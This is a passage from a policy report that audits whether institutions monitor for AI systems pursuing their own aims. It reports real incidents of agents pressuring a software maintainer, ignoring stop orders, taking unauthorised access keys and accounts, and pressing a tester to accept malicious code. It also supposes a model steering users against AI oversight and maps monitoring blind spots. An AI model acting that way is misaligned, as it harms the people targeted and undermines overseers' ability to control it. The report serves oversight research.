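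In practice, access has been difficult. In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had put researchers through burdensome procedures that often left them with partial or unreliable data. In December it fined X €120 million for several breaches, including obstructing researchers' access to public data. The route to non-public data was still new then, and an auditor should check how many applications regulators have approved since. Even a smooth application takes months, so this route is better suited to studying the last election than to finding a campaign that is under way.

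### Four months of AI-written comments on Reddit

An unauthorised experiment gives some idea of how well these defences work. Between November 2024 and March 2025, a team at the University of Zurich posted AI-written comments from dozens of accounts on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to change it. Willison notes in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* that team members reviewed each comment before it went up. The Express Tribune's *University researchers run bot experiment on Reddit users without consent* reports that the accounts made more than 1,700 comments, and that some accounts claimed to belong to a sexual assault survivor or a domestic violence counsellor.

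The forum had 3.8 million members and experienced volunteer moderators, who had banned undisclosed AI comments. Users there publicly credit comments that change their minds, so the accounts' successes were visible too. Yet Ho (2025) reports that the moderators learned of the experiment from the researchers, who contacted them as a planned step of the study. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the moderators told members on a Saturday in late April. The commenting had ended at least several weeks earlier.

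Administrata's *Researchers secretly ran a massive unauthorized AI persuasion experiment on Reddit users*, a repost on a web forum and so a weak source, claims that the experiment used 34 accounts and that Reddit's spam filters eventually hid 21 of them from other users. If so, the filters did better than the moderators, but the accounts were classed as spam and apparently nobody asked why so many had set off the filters.

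The case is a modest test, because a small team ran it on a single forum and people controlled what was posted. A larger campaign would leave more traces, and Reddit may have improved its checks since. But the case still shows that AI-written personas could argue with strangers for four months on a closely moderated forum without anyone publicly raising an alarm. A misaligned AI would also have no ethics procedure requiring it to disclose what it had done.

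### What chatbot companies count in private conversations

Private conversations have no moderators or onlookers. When somebody talks to a chatbot, the developer or the maker of the companion app may hold the only record outside the user's account. If an AI writes to somebody through an encrypted service such as WhatsApp, the service can see which accounts are in contact but cannot read the messages unless the recipient reports them. Article 40 does not yet help much. ChatGPT's search feature had about 120 million monthly users in the EU in 2025, well above the threshold for the act's strictest rules, but at the end of that year the Commission was still considering whether those rules should apply to it.

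The most thorough public study of such conversations is Anthropic's *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, the company's chatbot, from one week in December 2025. The study looked for "disempowerment", meaning that a conversation leads a user to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that are not really their own, or act against their values. A small model discarded irrelevant conversations, such as requests for help with code, and a larger one, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest from "none" to "severe". The researchers worked with grouped summaries, so they did not have to read any particular person's messages.

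About one in 1,300 conversations (0.076 per cent) had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. Anthropic puts the rate at one in 2,100 for value judgements and one in 6,000 for actions. In typical severe cases, Claude confirmed a user's belief that family members or spies were conspiring against them, or wrote a string of romantic messages that the user sent word for word. These figures measure potential harm, while signs that a user had actually adopted a false belief appeared in 0.048 per cent of conversations and signs of a regretted action in 0.018 per cent. The true rates of actual harm are probably higher, since few people return to tell a chatbot that it misled them.

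Anthropic concluded that these harms came from users handing over their judgement, "not from Claude pushing in a certain direction", which is some evidence against crude manipulation. But Sharma and colleagues could examine only one conversation at a time, and they were not looking for a shared aim across conversations. Suppose a model told one user in fifty, whenever politics came up, that monitoring AI systems was a waste of public money, and supported this with accurate facts. Each conversation would probably be rated "none" or "mild". Someone would have to compare thousands of conversations to notice that the same opinion kept recurring.

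The study could also miss recruitment, because a user who agrees to open a bank account or rent a server for an AI may have no false beliefs and no regrets. The screening step also removed conversations in which the user showed malicious intent. That made sense for studying harm to users, but it might have excluded some of the people most willing to act as an AI's accomplices.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (27 October 2025) gives a different set of figures. It makes three separate estimates, which news stories sometimes merge.

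| Sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Possible suicidal planning or intent (for messages, also suicidal thoughts) | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

Some users appear in more than one row, so adding the rows together would count some people more than once. OpenAI warns that such rare signs are hard to measure and that its estimates may change. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users around that time, so each figure of 0.15 per cent would mean roughly 1.2 million people.

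Emotional attachment is the closest of the three to a precursor, because someone devoted to a chatbot might do it favours. But the figure measures only how users feel, so it would be the same whether or not the model had tried to win their devotion. Searches for this report found no comparable figures from the makers of dedicated companion apps, although attachment is much of what those apps sell. In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including Character.AI, Meta and OpenAI, to explain how they measure their chatbots' effects on children and teenagers.

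### The tools to look for a common direction already exist

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes how a model now writes short notes about warning signs in a user's earlier conversations, so that ChatGPT can treat later requests with more care. The notes cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others. OpenAI may extend the method to biology and cyber security, two of the three routes, but does not mention persuasion. Because the notes follow one person, they would not show that a model was trying to persuade a million people of the same thing.

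Anthropic has a tool that could watch for an AI that wins people over. In spring 2026 it let three outside groups, from Stanford, Oxford and the testing organisation METR, use the tool to ask their own questions about roughly 250,000 conversations each, according to Anthropic (2026). Claude answers a researcher's question for every conversation, and the researcher sees the resulting categories and percentages. The groups studied how people work with AI, how they feel while using it, and how much time coding agents save. None of the groups asked whether Claude raised political opinions unprompted or asked users for favours, but the tool could handle both questions.

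Anthropic found that a badly worded question can lead to conversations being sorted into misleading categories, and that such errors are hard to catch when nobody is allowed to read the originals. A more basic problem is that Claude would be assessing its own conduct, and if it were misaligned, its answers would be weak evidence. A model from another company could do the assessment, but Anthropic would have to find a way to let it read private conversations.

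### What the persuasion experiments measured

Researchers know much more about how persuasive AI can be than about whether any AI is using that ability for its own ends. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, is the largest comparison with skilled humans. First released in June, it includes four experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations.

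In the first three, a volunteer rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and then rated it again. The volunteers were not told whether the persuader was a person or an AI. For comparison, some volunteers chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. The table shows how much further the AI moved opinion than each group of people did.

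| Human persuaders | AI's lead, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching against the AI | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 5.9 |

In the fourth experiment, volunteers could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI increased donations by 21.3 per cent of the bonus, compared with 6.6 per cent for canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years.

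The AI's lead seems to come mostly from writing more text, faster. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. Conversations with more factual claims persuaded people more, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones.

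AI is probably most persuasive in private conversations with a chatbot, where outsiders see least. A chatbot known to be an AI can answer instantly and at length. An AI posing as a person on a public forum has to write at a believable pace, so it gives up much of its advantage in each conversation, although it can hold thousands at once.

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the volunteers again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect on those who replied had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect of the human persuaders was no longer detectable, and neither was any effect on donations. One short chat evidently does not change many minds for good. The experiments did not test the effect of talking to the same chatbot every day, as many people do. The volunteers were also paid to take part, so they were probably more attentive than somebody scrolling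 through a feed.

The institute measured what models can do when told to persuade. Nothing public suggests that it can see what models tell their ordinary users, so it is not monitoring those conversations for persuasion. Its work helps anyone who wants to do so, because it suggests counting long replies full of claims that all favour one side.

### Pressure on people in key posts

An AI that could persuade a few hundred well-placed people would not need to persuade millions. The security services already warn officials about approaches from strangers. MI5, the UK's domestic security service, said in 2021 that hostile states had used fake profiles on professional networking sites to approach at least 10,000 British people over five years. In 2025 somebody used AI to imitate Marco Rubio's voice and writing style and contacted at least five people, including three foreign ministers. The State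 Department warned its diplomats but did not publicly identify who was responsible.

These warnings concern impostors and offer little protection against a chatbot that an official has chosen to consult. Sharma and colleagues mention that British members of parliament appear to use AI to help write speeches. If one model gave the same slant to fifty members' speeches, each office would see only its own drafts, and the company running the model might be the only organisation able to compare them. Lobbying registers would not help, because they record people and firms paid to influence officials.

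A parliament or ministry that bought a chatbot service for its staff could do some of this monitoring itself. If it kept the logs, its security team could check whether the model tended to bring up particular policies, especially on AI. Staff would be entitled to ask who could read the results, since ministers could use the same logs to see which officials disagreed with them.

### How the persuasion route scores

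Many people watch for humans who use AI to persuade, but there is no public evidence up to November 2026 that anyone routinely watches for an AI that persuades people for its own purposes.

| Question | AI-run accounts shift public opinion | An AI manipulates or recruits individuals in private | An AI puts pressure on people in key posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does anyone hold the data? | Yes, the platforms | Yes for hosted chatbots, often no for encrypted messages and models on private hardware | In pieces: employers, chatbot companies, the people themselves |
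| Does anyone search it for this sign? | Yes for networks of fake accounts, no for AI accounts that are open about it | Only for distress, attachment and distorted judgement; none found for recruitment or a common direction | Yes for impostors; none found for slanted advice |
| Can the AI be the suspect? | None found; government mandates name foreign actors | Partly; Anthropic's study rates the model's conduct but does not look for an aim | None found |
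| May or must the searcher pass findings on? | May | May, within privacy law | May |
| Does a recipient compare routes? | None found; European offices compare platforms with one another | None found | None found |

The fourth row lists fewer duties here than for the other routes, because reporting laws mostly cover single serious incidents, which gradual influence seldom produces. Most frontier safety frameworks leave persuasion out, so they do not make up for this.

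Public accounts are the best covered of the three. The platforms already have the staff and the data, and they mainly lack a category for a network with no person behind it. Private conversations are the worst covered, even though the companies could search them with tools they already own. Like every other outsider, the proposed AI Influence Observatory would lack access to the evidence it most needs, which is in the companies' logs.

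## Checking the bodies that look across all routes: AI safety institutes, intelligence agencies and independent observatories

A few public bodies get inside access, at least to the models. The UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the European Union's AI Office all study the dangers of advanced models on more than one route. Intelligence agencies also have wide remits, and several independent groups collect reports of AI systems misbehaving in any setting. If anyone already compares break-ins with laboratory orders and recruitment attempts, it is probably one of these bodies.

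### Testing models and watching them

A government institute can test a model before release, while the developer can still change it or hold it back. After release, the institute can test the model again in the form the public uses, or monitor what it does for users. Testing requires access to the model, but monitoring requires records of its use, which an institute that is good at testing may not have.

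| Institute | Tests before release | Tests after release | Watches deployed systems | Legal power over developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Yes, by agreement | Yes | None found, but it has funded an outside observatory | None |
| CAISI | Yes, by agreement | Yes, including Chinese models | None found | None |
| EU AI Office | Mainly reads developers' own reports | Has the power to | None found | Can demand information and access, order changes and impose fines |

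The UK institute is part of the government's science and technology department and has the broadest testing programme of the three. By the end of 2025 it had tested more than 30 advanced models. It tests their ability to hack, to help with biological and chemical weapons, and to persuade people, and it took part in the large comparison of AI with skilled human persuaders. It also tests some of the skills a model would need to survive on its own, such as obtaining computing power and copying itself to a new machine. Developers voluntarily give the institute early access, sometimes to versions without the usual safety filters, so that it can measure what the model itself can do. No law lets the institute insist on seeing a model or delay a release.

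CAISI belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology and also relies on voluntary agreements. It was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, when the Commerce Department renamed it and told it to concentrate on "demonstrable" risks such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Persuasion was not on that list. CAISI has done useful work on AI systems after their release. In 2025 it found flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent that could have let an attacker take over a user's session, and OpenAI fixed them. It also tested models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which any institute could do without DeepSeek's cooperation because the models are open-weight.

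The EU AI Office has powers that the other two lack. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents from the developers of general-purpose models, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, and require a developer to reduce a serious risk or withdraw the model. It can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers do not need its approval before release, but those that follow the EU's code of practice send it a report on a powerful model's risks by the time the model goes on sale. The code covers all three routes and loss of control. In 2025 the office sought outside contractors to help it assess each of these risks. An auditor should ask whether the office has used its power to evaluate a model.

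None of the three appears to have routine access to developers' logs. The AI Office could probably ask a developer what its monitoring had found, but it would have to know what to ask about.

Even an AI safety institute may not monitor its own tests as they run. In August 2026 the UK institute reported 17 unsanctioned actions by agents during its cyber tests, including the attempt to press a volunteer into accepting malicious code. The volunteer recognised the attempt and refused the code. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 15 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. The testers had allowed internet access and deliberately switched off the developers' filters against hacking. The think tank found that nobody was monitoring in real time in any of that summer's incidents, including the UK institute's. But it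 also judged the UK institute's account the fullest and most rigorous of the summer's disclosures.

### Review before release in the United States

Executive Order 14409, the June 2026 order that also created Gold Eagle, provides for a federal review of advanced models before release. How much this adds depends on whether a developer can decline, how long the government has, and whether officials run their own tests or only read the developer's results. An auditor should check these details in the latest guidance.

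A strict compulsory review would be out of character for this administration. Trump has ruled out federal AI regulation, although some industry leaders have asked for it, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?*. Six companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, voluntarily signed an accord at the White House on 29 September that calls for outside reviews and risk assessments, but it seems to have no legal force.

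Even a strict review would end on the day of release. It could show that a model can recruit people or break into servers, which would help other institutions know what to look for, but it could not detect a copy of the model doing either six months later.

### Whom intelligence agencies may target

Intelligence agencies can read material that no institute or researcher can, but the law limits whom they may target. In the United States, the CIA and the National Security Agency (NSA) work mainly on foreign targets, while the FBI does most of the intelligence work at home. Executive Order 12333 (1981) restricts what agencies may collect about "US persons", who include citizens, permanent residents and American companies. To wiretap a target inside the country for intelligence purposes, the government generally needs an order from a special court, which requires good reason to believe that the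 target is a foreign power or an agent of one.

These rules would be a poor fit for an AI acting for itself. Suppose the agent that borrowed a freelancer's name rents a server in Ohio. If the freelancer is American, the records belong to a US company and name a US citizen. The agent is not a foreign government or terrorist group and does not work for one, so the usual grounds for intelligence surveillance do not apply. If the server were abroad, the NSA would have more freedom, but it would still need a reason to be interested. The FBI could investigate a break-in without knowing who was behind it, but an agent that only rents a server has committed no obvious crime.

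British law is a little more flexible. Under the Security Service Act 1989, MI5's job is to protect national security, particularly against espionage, terrorism and sabotage, whether or not a foreign state is involved. In October 2025 its director general, Ken McCallum, said the service was looking at potential future risks from autonomous AI systems that might evade human control. This is the clearest public sign found that a security service treats an AI as a possible suspect. McCallum did not say how many people were working on this or what they were searching.

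American agencies have said more about protecting AI systems than about monitoring them. The NSA set up an AI Security Center in 2023, largely to help defend AI systems against theft and tampering. On the weapons route, the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the US nuclear stockpile, has tested Anthropic's models and helped the company build a filter for worrying nuclear questions, but this is not monitoring either. Government help is particularly valuable on this route because much of the knowledge is classified and private testers cannot work with it.

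Outsiders cannot find out whether analysts who track foreign hackers ever consider a misaligned AI, or how much intelligence agencies receive from cloud companies, so the entry for both questions is "cannot be known".

### What the Super Intelligence Force has to do

On 4 October 2026 President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The name follows an order telling federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Clayton coordinates the work of all the US intelligence agencies (Financial Express, *Who is Jay Clayton?*), so he is one of the few officials who could ask for evidence on persuasion-led, cyber-led and weapons-led threats.

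The task force is to coordinate federal policy and handle the government's dealings with AI companies, consumers, religious organisations, public interest groups and operators of critical infrastructure, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). It has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI, so its report is due around February 2027. Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*, citing the Wall Street Journal, says the group will examine existing laws and recommend responses to threats such as AI-enabled cyberattacks. Its charter also includes preventing overregulation.

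Most of this is policy work, but the task force's instruction to AI companies to report incidents bears directly on monitoring. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force had started work and issued the instruction by 16 October. The task force warned that it would not tolerate "a failure to take responsibility", but it is unclear what it could do to a company that did not report. El Cronista notes that Trump's announcement did not indicate the group's authority or oversight duties. Nothing released by early October gave it a role in enforcing the White House accord.

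The group's membership suggests which evidence will reach it easily. According to Eastern Eye's *Trump's AI power move*, Clayton's colleagues are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the under secretary of defense for research and engineering; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. Ferguson's agency has already demanded information from chatbot companies, so it could contribute evidence on private persuasion. None of the four comes from CISA, CAISI or the health department office that handles DNA screening. Clayton could invite those agencies to contribute, but there is no public evidence that he has.

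### How the Loss of Control Observatory finds its cases

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, runs the most ambitious public attempt to monitor deployed AI systems, with funding from the UK institute. Its Loss of Control Observatory searches X for posts that show an AI lying to its user, ignoring instructions or getting around restrictions. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) describes the method and its results from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026. The paper defines "scheming" as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, and also counts "scheming-related" behaviour, which may be only covert or only misaligned.

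| Stage | Number left |
|---|---|
| Posts that mention AI, use a suspicious or alarmed phrase, and include an image or a link to a chat | 3,391,950 |
| Posts that a cheap AI model flags as possibly relevant | 183,420 |
| Posts that a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, scores at 5 or more out of 9 | 895 |
| Separate incidents after merging duplicates | 698 |

Many of the 183,420 posts that the paper calls transcripts probably show nothing of interest, because the researchers told the first model to include anything doubtful. The 698 incidents were selected much more strictly. To score 5, a post must contain clear evidence of behaviour that looks misaligned or covert, with an ordinary explanation less likely. Even then, the evidence may be partial, the behaviour minor or the source slightly doubtful. Of these incidents, 516 scored exactly 5, only one scored 8, and none scored 9.

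To check the scoring, two experts rated 52 posts by hand. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance, they agreed with each other at 0.70, and Claude agreed with their joint score at 0.77. This is respectable for a small sample. But some of the incidents involved Claude, which could underrate them if it is biased in its own favour. The researchers found that adding a second model, GPT-5.4, did not improve the scores overall, but they did not report a separate check on the incidents involving Claude.

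In the highest-scoring case, an agent submitted code to matplotlib, a widely used piece of open-source software. When a volunteer maintainer rejected the code, the agent published a blog post accusing him of prejudice and "gatekeeping". The agent's owner later released its instructions, which had not told it to do anything like this. In effect, the agent had put public pressure on a person responsible for shared infrastructure. Another agent ignored repeated orders to stop, opened an email account with its user's address and began obtaining an access key for itself. A third lost access to Discord, a chat service, and kept posting through another agent's account.

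These are small real-world examples of three of the nine precursors: pressure on people in key posts, unexplained accounts and agents acting outside their authorised scope. None came close to a catastrophe. Shaffer Shane and colleagues accept that the most damaging cases in the collection, such as deleted databases, may have been mistakes rather than schemes.

### What the fivefold rise shows

The Observatory counted 65 incidents in its first month and 319 in its last, a 4.9-fold rise. More general discussion of AI cannot explain this, because over the same period posts that passed the first filter rose 1.7-fold and posts expressing a negative reaction to AI rose 1.3-fold.

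Neither comparison measures how much work AI agents were doing, which is the figure needed most. If agents did five times as many tasks in March as in October, incidents could have risen fivefold with no change in how often agents misbehaved. Several new coding models appeared in those months, along with OpenClaw, a free program for running personal agents. People may also have become better at recording odd behaviour. Shaffer Shane and colleagues mention these possibilities and say their method cannot reliably track changes in models' tendency to scheme.

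The Observatory's sources make the problem worse. Software developers posted most of the 2026 cases, according to Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026), and every case comes from X. A new coding tool popular with developers on X could therefore push up the count, while an AI misbehaving in a hospital or a ministry might never appear. The true number of incidents is almost certainly higher than the recorded total, but nobody can say by how much. Elon Musk controls both X and the AI developer xAI, whose chatbot Grok appears in the data, so the project also depends on access from a company with an interest in the results.

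Later counts do not climb steadily. *AI 'loss of control' cases nearly double in a month* (The News International, August 2026) reports a jump from June to July, and *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (Sina, 2026) gives the monthly figures. The last row below comes from *英国AI失控事件激增* (DoNews, 2026), a machine-written summary.

| Period | Incidents | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| 12 October to 12 November 2025 | 65 | 2.0 |
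| 9 February to 12 March 2026 | 319 | 10.0 |
| June 2026 | 158 | 5.3 |
| July 2026 | 306 | 9.9 |
| 30 days to 7 August 2026 | about 339 | 11.3 |

July's count was almost twice June's but roughly level with late winter's. News reports differ on whether the total of 1,664 incidents by early August covers 2026 alone or everything since monitoring began. Either way, the average from mid-March to early August was between about six and nine a day, below the ten a day in the last month the paper covers. If the Observatory kept its method unchanged, the count rose sharply over the winter, fell back, and returned to a slightly higher peak in the summer. Product launches and news coverage could explain this pattern as easily as any change in the models.

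The Observatory is much better evidence that certain behaviour happens at all. Before it, most examples of AI systems deceiving people or evading restrictions came from experiments, and a sceptic could reasonably blame the experimental setup. The Observatory's cases happened in ordinary use. Developers could supply the missing number by publishing how many hours their agents work each month.

### METR's 44 incidents

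METR, the testing organisation, keeps a smaller and more detailed catalogue called *Documented AI Agent Incidents*. By mid-2026 it listed 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against the user's intention. METR found 18 in its own tests of models' abilities and 24 in public documents, and companies supplied the other two anonymously. METR leaves out experiments designed to provoke bad behaviour.

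The catalogue grades each case on overreach (how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task) and deception (what it did to avoid discovery). In 25 cases the agent did both, and in five it took steps that might have fooled a user even on closer inspection. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every case.

That conclusion is encouraging but partly circular, because the catalogue includes only incidents that somebody noticed. METR says it cannot rule out much worse cases that companies missed or kept to themselves. The monitoring also has to be running to catch an incident, and it was not running during the Hugging Face break-in.

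The catalogue is a poor guide to which company has the worst-behaved models. Of the 24 public cases, 21 come from Anthropic's reports on its own models and three from OpenAI, probably because Anthropic publishes so much. There are only two anonymous cases, but they show that companies will tell a trusted outsider some things they would not announce under their own names.

### Seven indicators and a warning scale

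The Institute for Security and Technology has tried to turn such evidence into a warning system. Its February 2026 report, by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, proposes seven indicators:

- scheming, the covert pursuit of misaligned goals
- manipulation of vulnerable people or of the system's operators
- deception
- self-preserving behaviour, such as resisting shutdown
- unauthorised resource acquisition, which includes recruiting human helpers
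- goal misgeneralisation, when a system competently pursues the wrong goal in a new situation
- drift, a gradual loss of alignment during use

A scale from 0 to 5 then shows how serious the evidence has become. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* explains that the think tank hopes the scale will help policymakers decide when to intervene.

| Level | Main criteria |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nobody has observed any indicator |
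| 1 | Indications appear only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings on the same indicator |
| 3 | Multiple incidents in real use with a consistent pattern |
| 4 | Widespread incidents; three or more indicators in one case; strategic concealment; measurable harm |
| 5 | Controls fail, and there are few ways to contain large-scale harm |

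In August the think tank rated the summer's incidents at Level 2. It considered the break-in at Hugging Face, the intrusions during Anthropic's evaluations and the UK institute's cyber tests. It chose that level because the agents' behaviour had reached real systems and all three cases involved acquiring resources without authorisation.

The rating looks low by the scale's own wording. Three incidents involving two developers, with the same pattern in each, come close to the description of Level 3. The think tank found unauthorised resource acquisition, deception and manipulation in the UK case, and three indicators in one case is a criterion for Level 4. The agent in that case also invented people to hide behind, which is arguably strategic concealment.

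Level 2 is a defensible rating because the incidents began as tests and were not widespread. One alarming case would also not be enough if a level requires all its criteria, but the published summary of the scale is unclear about whether it requires all of them or just one. Until this is clarified, two careful analysts could rate the same evidence two levels apart, which makes the scale hard to use as a warning. The February report also found that all seven indicators had already appeared in experiments, academic research and deployed products, so the scale had arguably reached Level 2 before the summer.

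### What news-based databases add

Two older collections record AI incidents of every kind, mostly from news reports. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) reports that one of them, the AI Incident Database, added 148 incident records from May to July 2026. In May, Atherton had reported 109 for the previous three months. Some of the recorded events happened earlier, so the increase is weak evidence that AI caused more trouble in the summer. The database contained only a small fraction of the cases that the Loss of Control Observatory found, probably because few journalists write about coding agents that ignore instructions.

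The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, says its automated monitor had gathered about 18,700 incidents and hazards from news articles by November 2026. The monitor can lose a lot of detail. One entry, *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026), records the Observatory's entire July count of more than 300 cases as a single incident. The monitor also records some persuasion cases, such as AI bots manipulating political debate, but only after a reporter has found them.

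Each collection would miss a different part of the evidence.

| Collection | Cyber-led | Weapons-led | Persuasion-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of Control Observatory | Covers agents whose users notice and post; misses quiet ones | Would miss a DNA order or a hidden client | Misses persuasion that works, since the user would not complain |
| METR's catalogue | Covers agents in tests and inside some companies | Has no view of suppliers or laboratories | Has little view of ordinary conversations |
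| The seven indicators | Fit this route well, but depend on others' disclosures | None concerns weapons | Manipulation and deception fit, but the think tank has no chat logs |
| News-based databases | Cover break-ins that reach the news | Cover cases that reach the news | Cover campaigns that reach the news |

Coverage is weakest on the weapons route. A model that gave accurate help with a pathogen, openly and exactly as its user asked, would not trigger any of the seven indicators, and the user would be unlikely to post a screenshot of the exchange on X.

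### How the cross-route bodies score

These results use public evidence up to November 2026.

| Question | AI safety institutes | Intelligence agencies | Observatories and catalogues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does anyone hold the data? | Test results, but no routine access to logs | Cannot be known in full | Only public posts, news and what companies disclose |
| Does anyone search it for signs on each route? | They test for abilities; none found watching deployed models | Cannot be known | Yes for agents that break rules, little for persuasion, almost nothing for weapons |
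| Can the AI be the suspect? | Yes | Yes in principle at MI5; US surveillance law is written for people and foreign powers | Yes |
| May or must the searcher pass findings on? | May, within agreements with developers and confidentiality rules | May, within secrecy and privacy law | May, and usually publishes |
| Does a recipient compare routes? | For one model's test results, not for real incidents | Cannot be known | None found |

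The third row is unusually good because the institutes and observatories start from the possibility that an AI is responsible, which CERTs, DNA companies and social media platforms rarely consider. But they lack the records that would show whether that suspicion was right. The UK institute can test whether a model is able to open a bank account or recruit a stranger, but a bank or a chatbot company would have to tell it that a model had done so.

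Of all US posts, Clayton's comes closest to one that could bring the evidence together, because he can draw on intelligence agencies and now has a mandate to deal with AI companies. When the task force publishes its report, an auditor should look for a named office that receives signs from all three routes and has authority to ask companies for more. The report's recommendations about innovation, liability and cyberattacks could all be sensible without naming such an office.

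## Checking what the law requires to be reported, and which signs fall below the threshold

It is unclear whether the Super Intelligence Force can make AI companies report incidents. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws that require them to. These laws are relevant to the fourth question of the coverage test, whether an organisation that finds a sign may or must pass it on. Companies are only required to report what the law defines as an incident. The definitions mostly cover serious harm that has already happened, so few of the nine precursors meet them.

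### One definition in three US states

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, a scale that only the largest projects reach. These developers must report any "critical safety incident". AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the act, gives four clauses:

1. Unauthorised access to model weights, or changing or copying them without permission, results in death or bodily injury.
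2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such deception do not count.

A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable risk that a model will help to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

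Reports go to California's Office of Emergency Services, which may pass them to the federal government. The reports are exempt from public records requests, but the office must publish anonymised totals every year from January 2027, so an auditor will be able to see how often developers use the system.

New York's RAISE Act adopts California's definition, according to Sidhu and colleagues, but sets a shorter deadline. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul had proposed giving companies 15 days to report an incident, and requiring a report only once one had definitely occurred. Legislators insisted on 72 hours and on a duty that begins when a company reasonably believes an incident has occurred. Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

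Legislators had less success keeping a broad definition. An earlier bill in the New York State Senate covered certain events that gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". The first event on its list was a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested. That wording could have made several of the precursors reportable before anyone was hurt.

Illinois followed in 2026 with SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which repeats California's four clauses and sets the same 72-hour deadline as New York. Developers need not publish safety frameworks until January 2028 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026), but the section on incidents has no later start date. It should therefore apply from 1 January 2027, when the act takes effect according to the legislation tracker BillTrack50.

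### The EU's serious incidents

The EU's AI Act requires reports of a "serious incident". This is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four results:

- a death, or serious harm to somebody's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

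Article 73 applies this definition to high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The duties for these systems start in stages, so an auditor should check which ones already apply. Article 55 covers the most capable general-purpose models, which matter more here. Their developers must report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay", and the code of practice sets deadlines for these reports. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025, xAI signed only its safety chapter, and Meta declined.

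The code gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model, including the theft of its weights or an escape by the model. This is useful because it covers thefts that may not have hurt anyone yet. But the code cannot change the Act, so a company could argue that a breach without serious harm is not a "serious incident".

### Cyber rules that bind the victim

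The cyber rules put the duty to report on the organisation that suffers a break-in. Under NIS2, companies in sectors such as energy, water, health and cloud computing must report significant incidents. An incident can count as significant if it is merely capable of causing severe disruption, financial loss or considerable damage to others. NIS2 therefore requires reports before harm occurs more readily than the AI laws do.

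The US equivalent is the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022, or CIRCIA. It has no effect on companies until CISA issues a final rule. CISA proposed a rule in April 2024, missed the October 2025 deadline for the final version and moved its target to May 2026. An auditor should check whether CISA has issued the final rule and when it takes effect.

| Rule | Who receives the report | Deadline |
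|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours to a suitable authority if death or serious injury is imminent |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | New office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |
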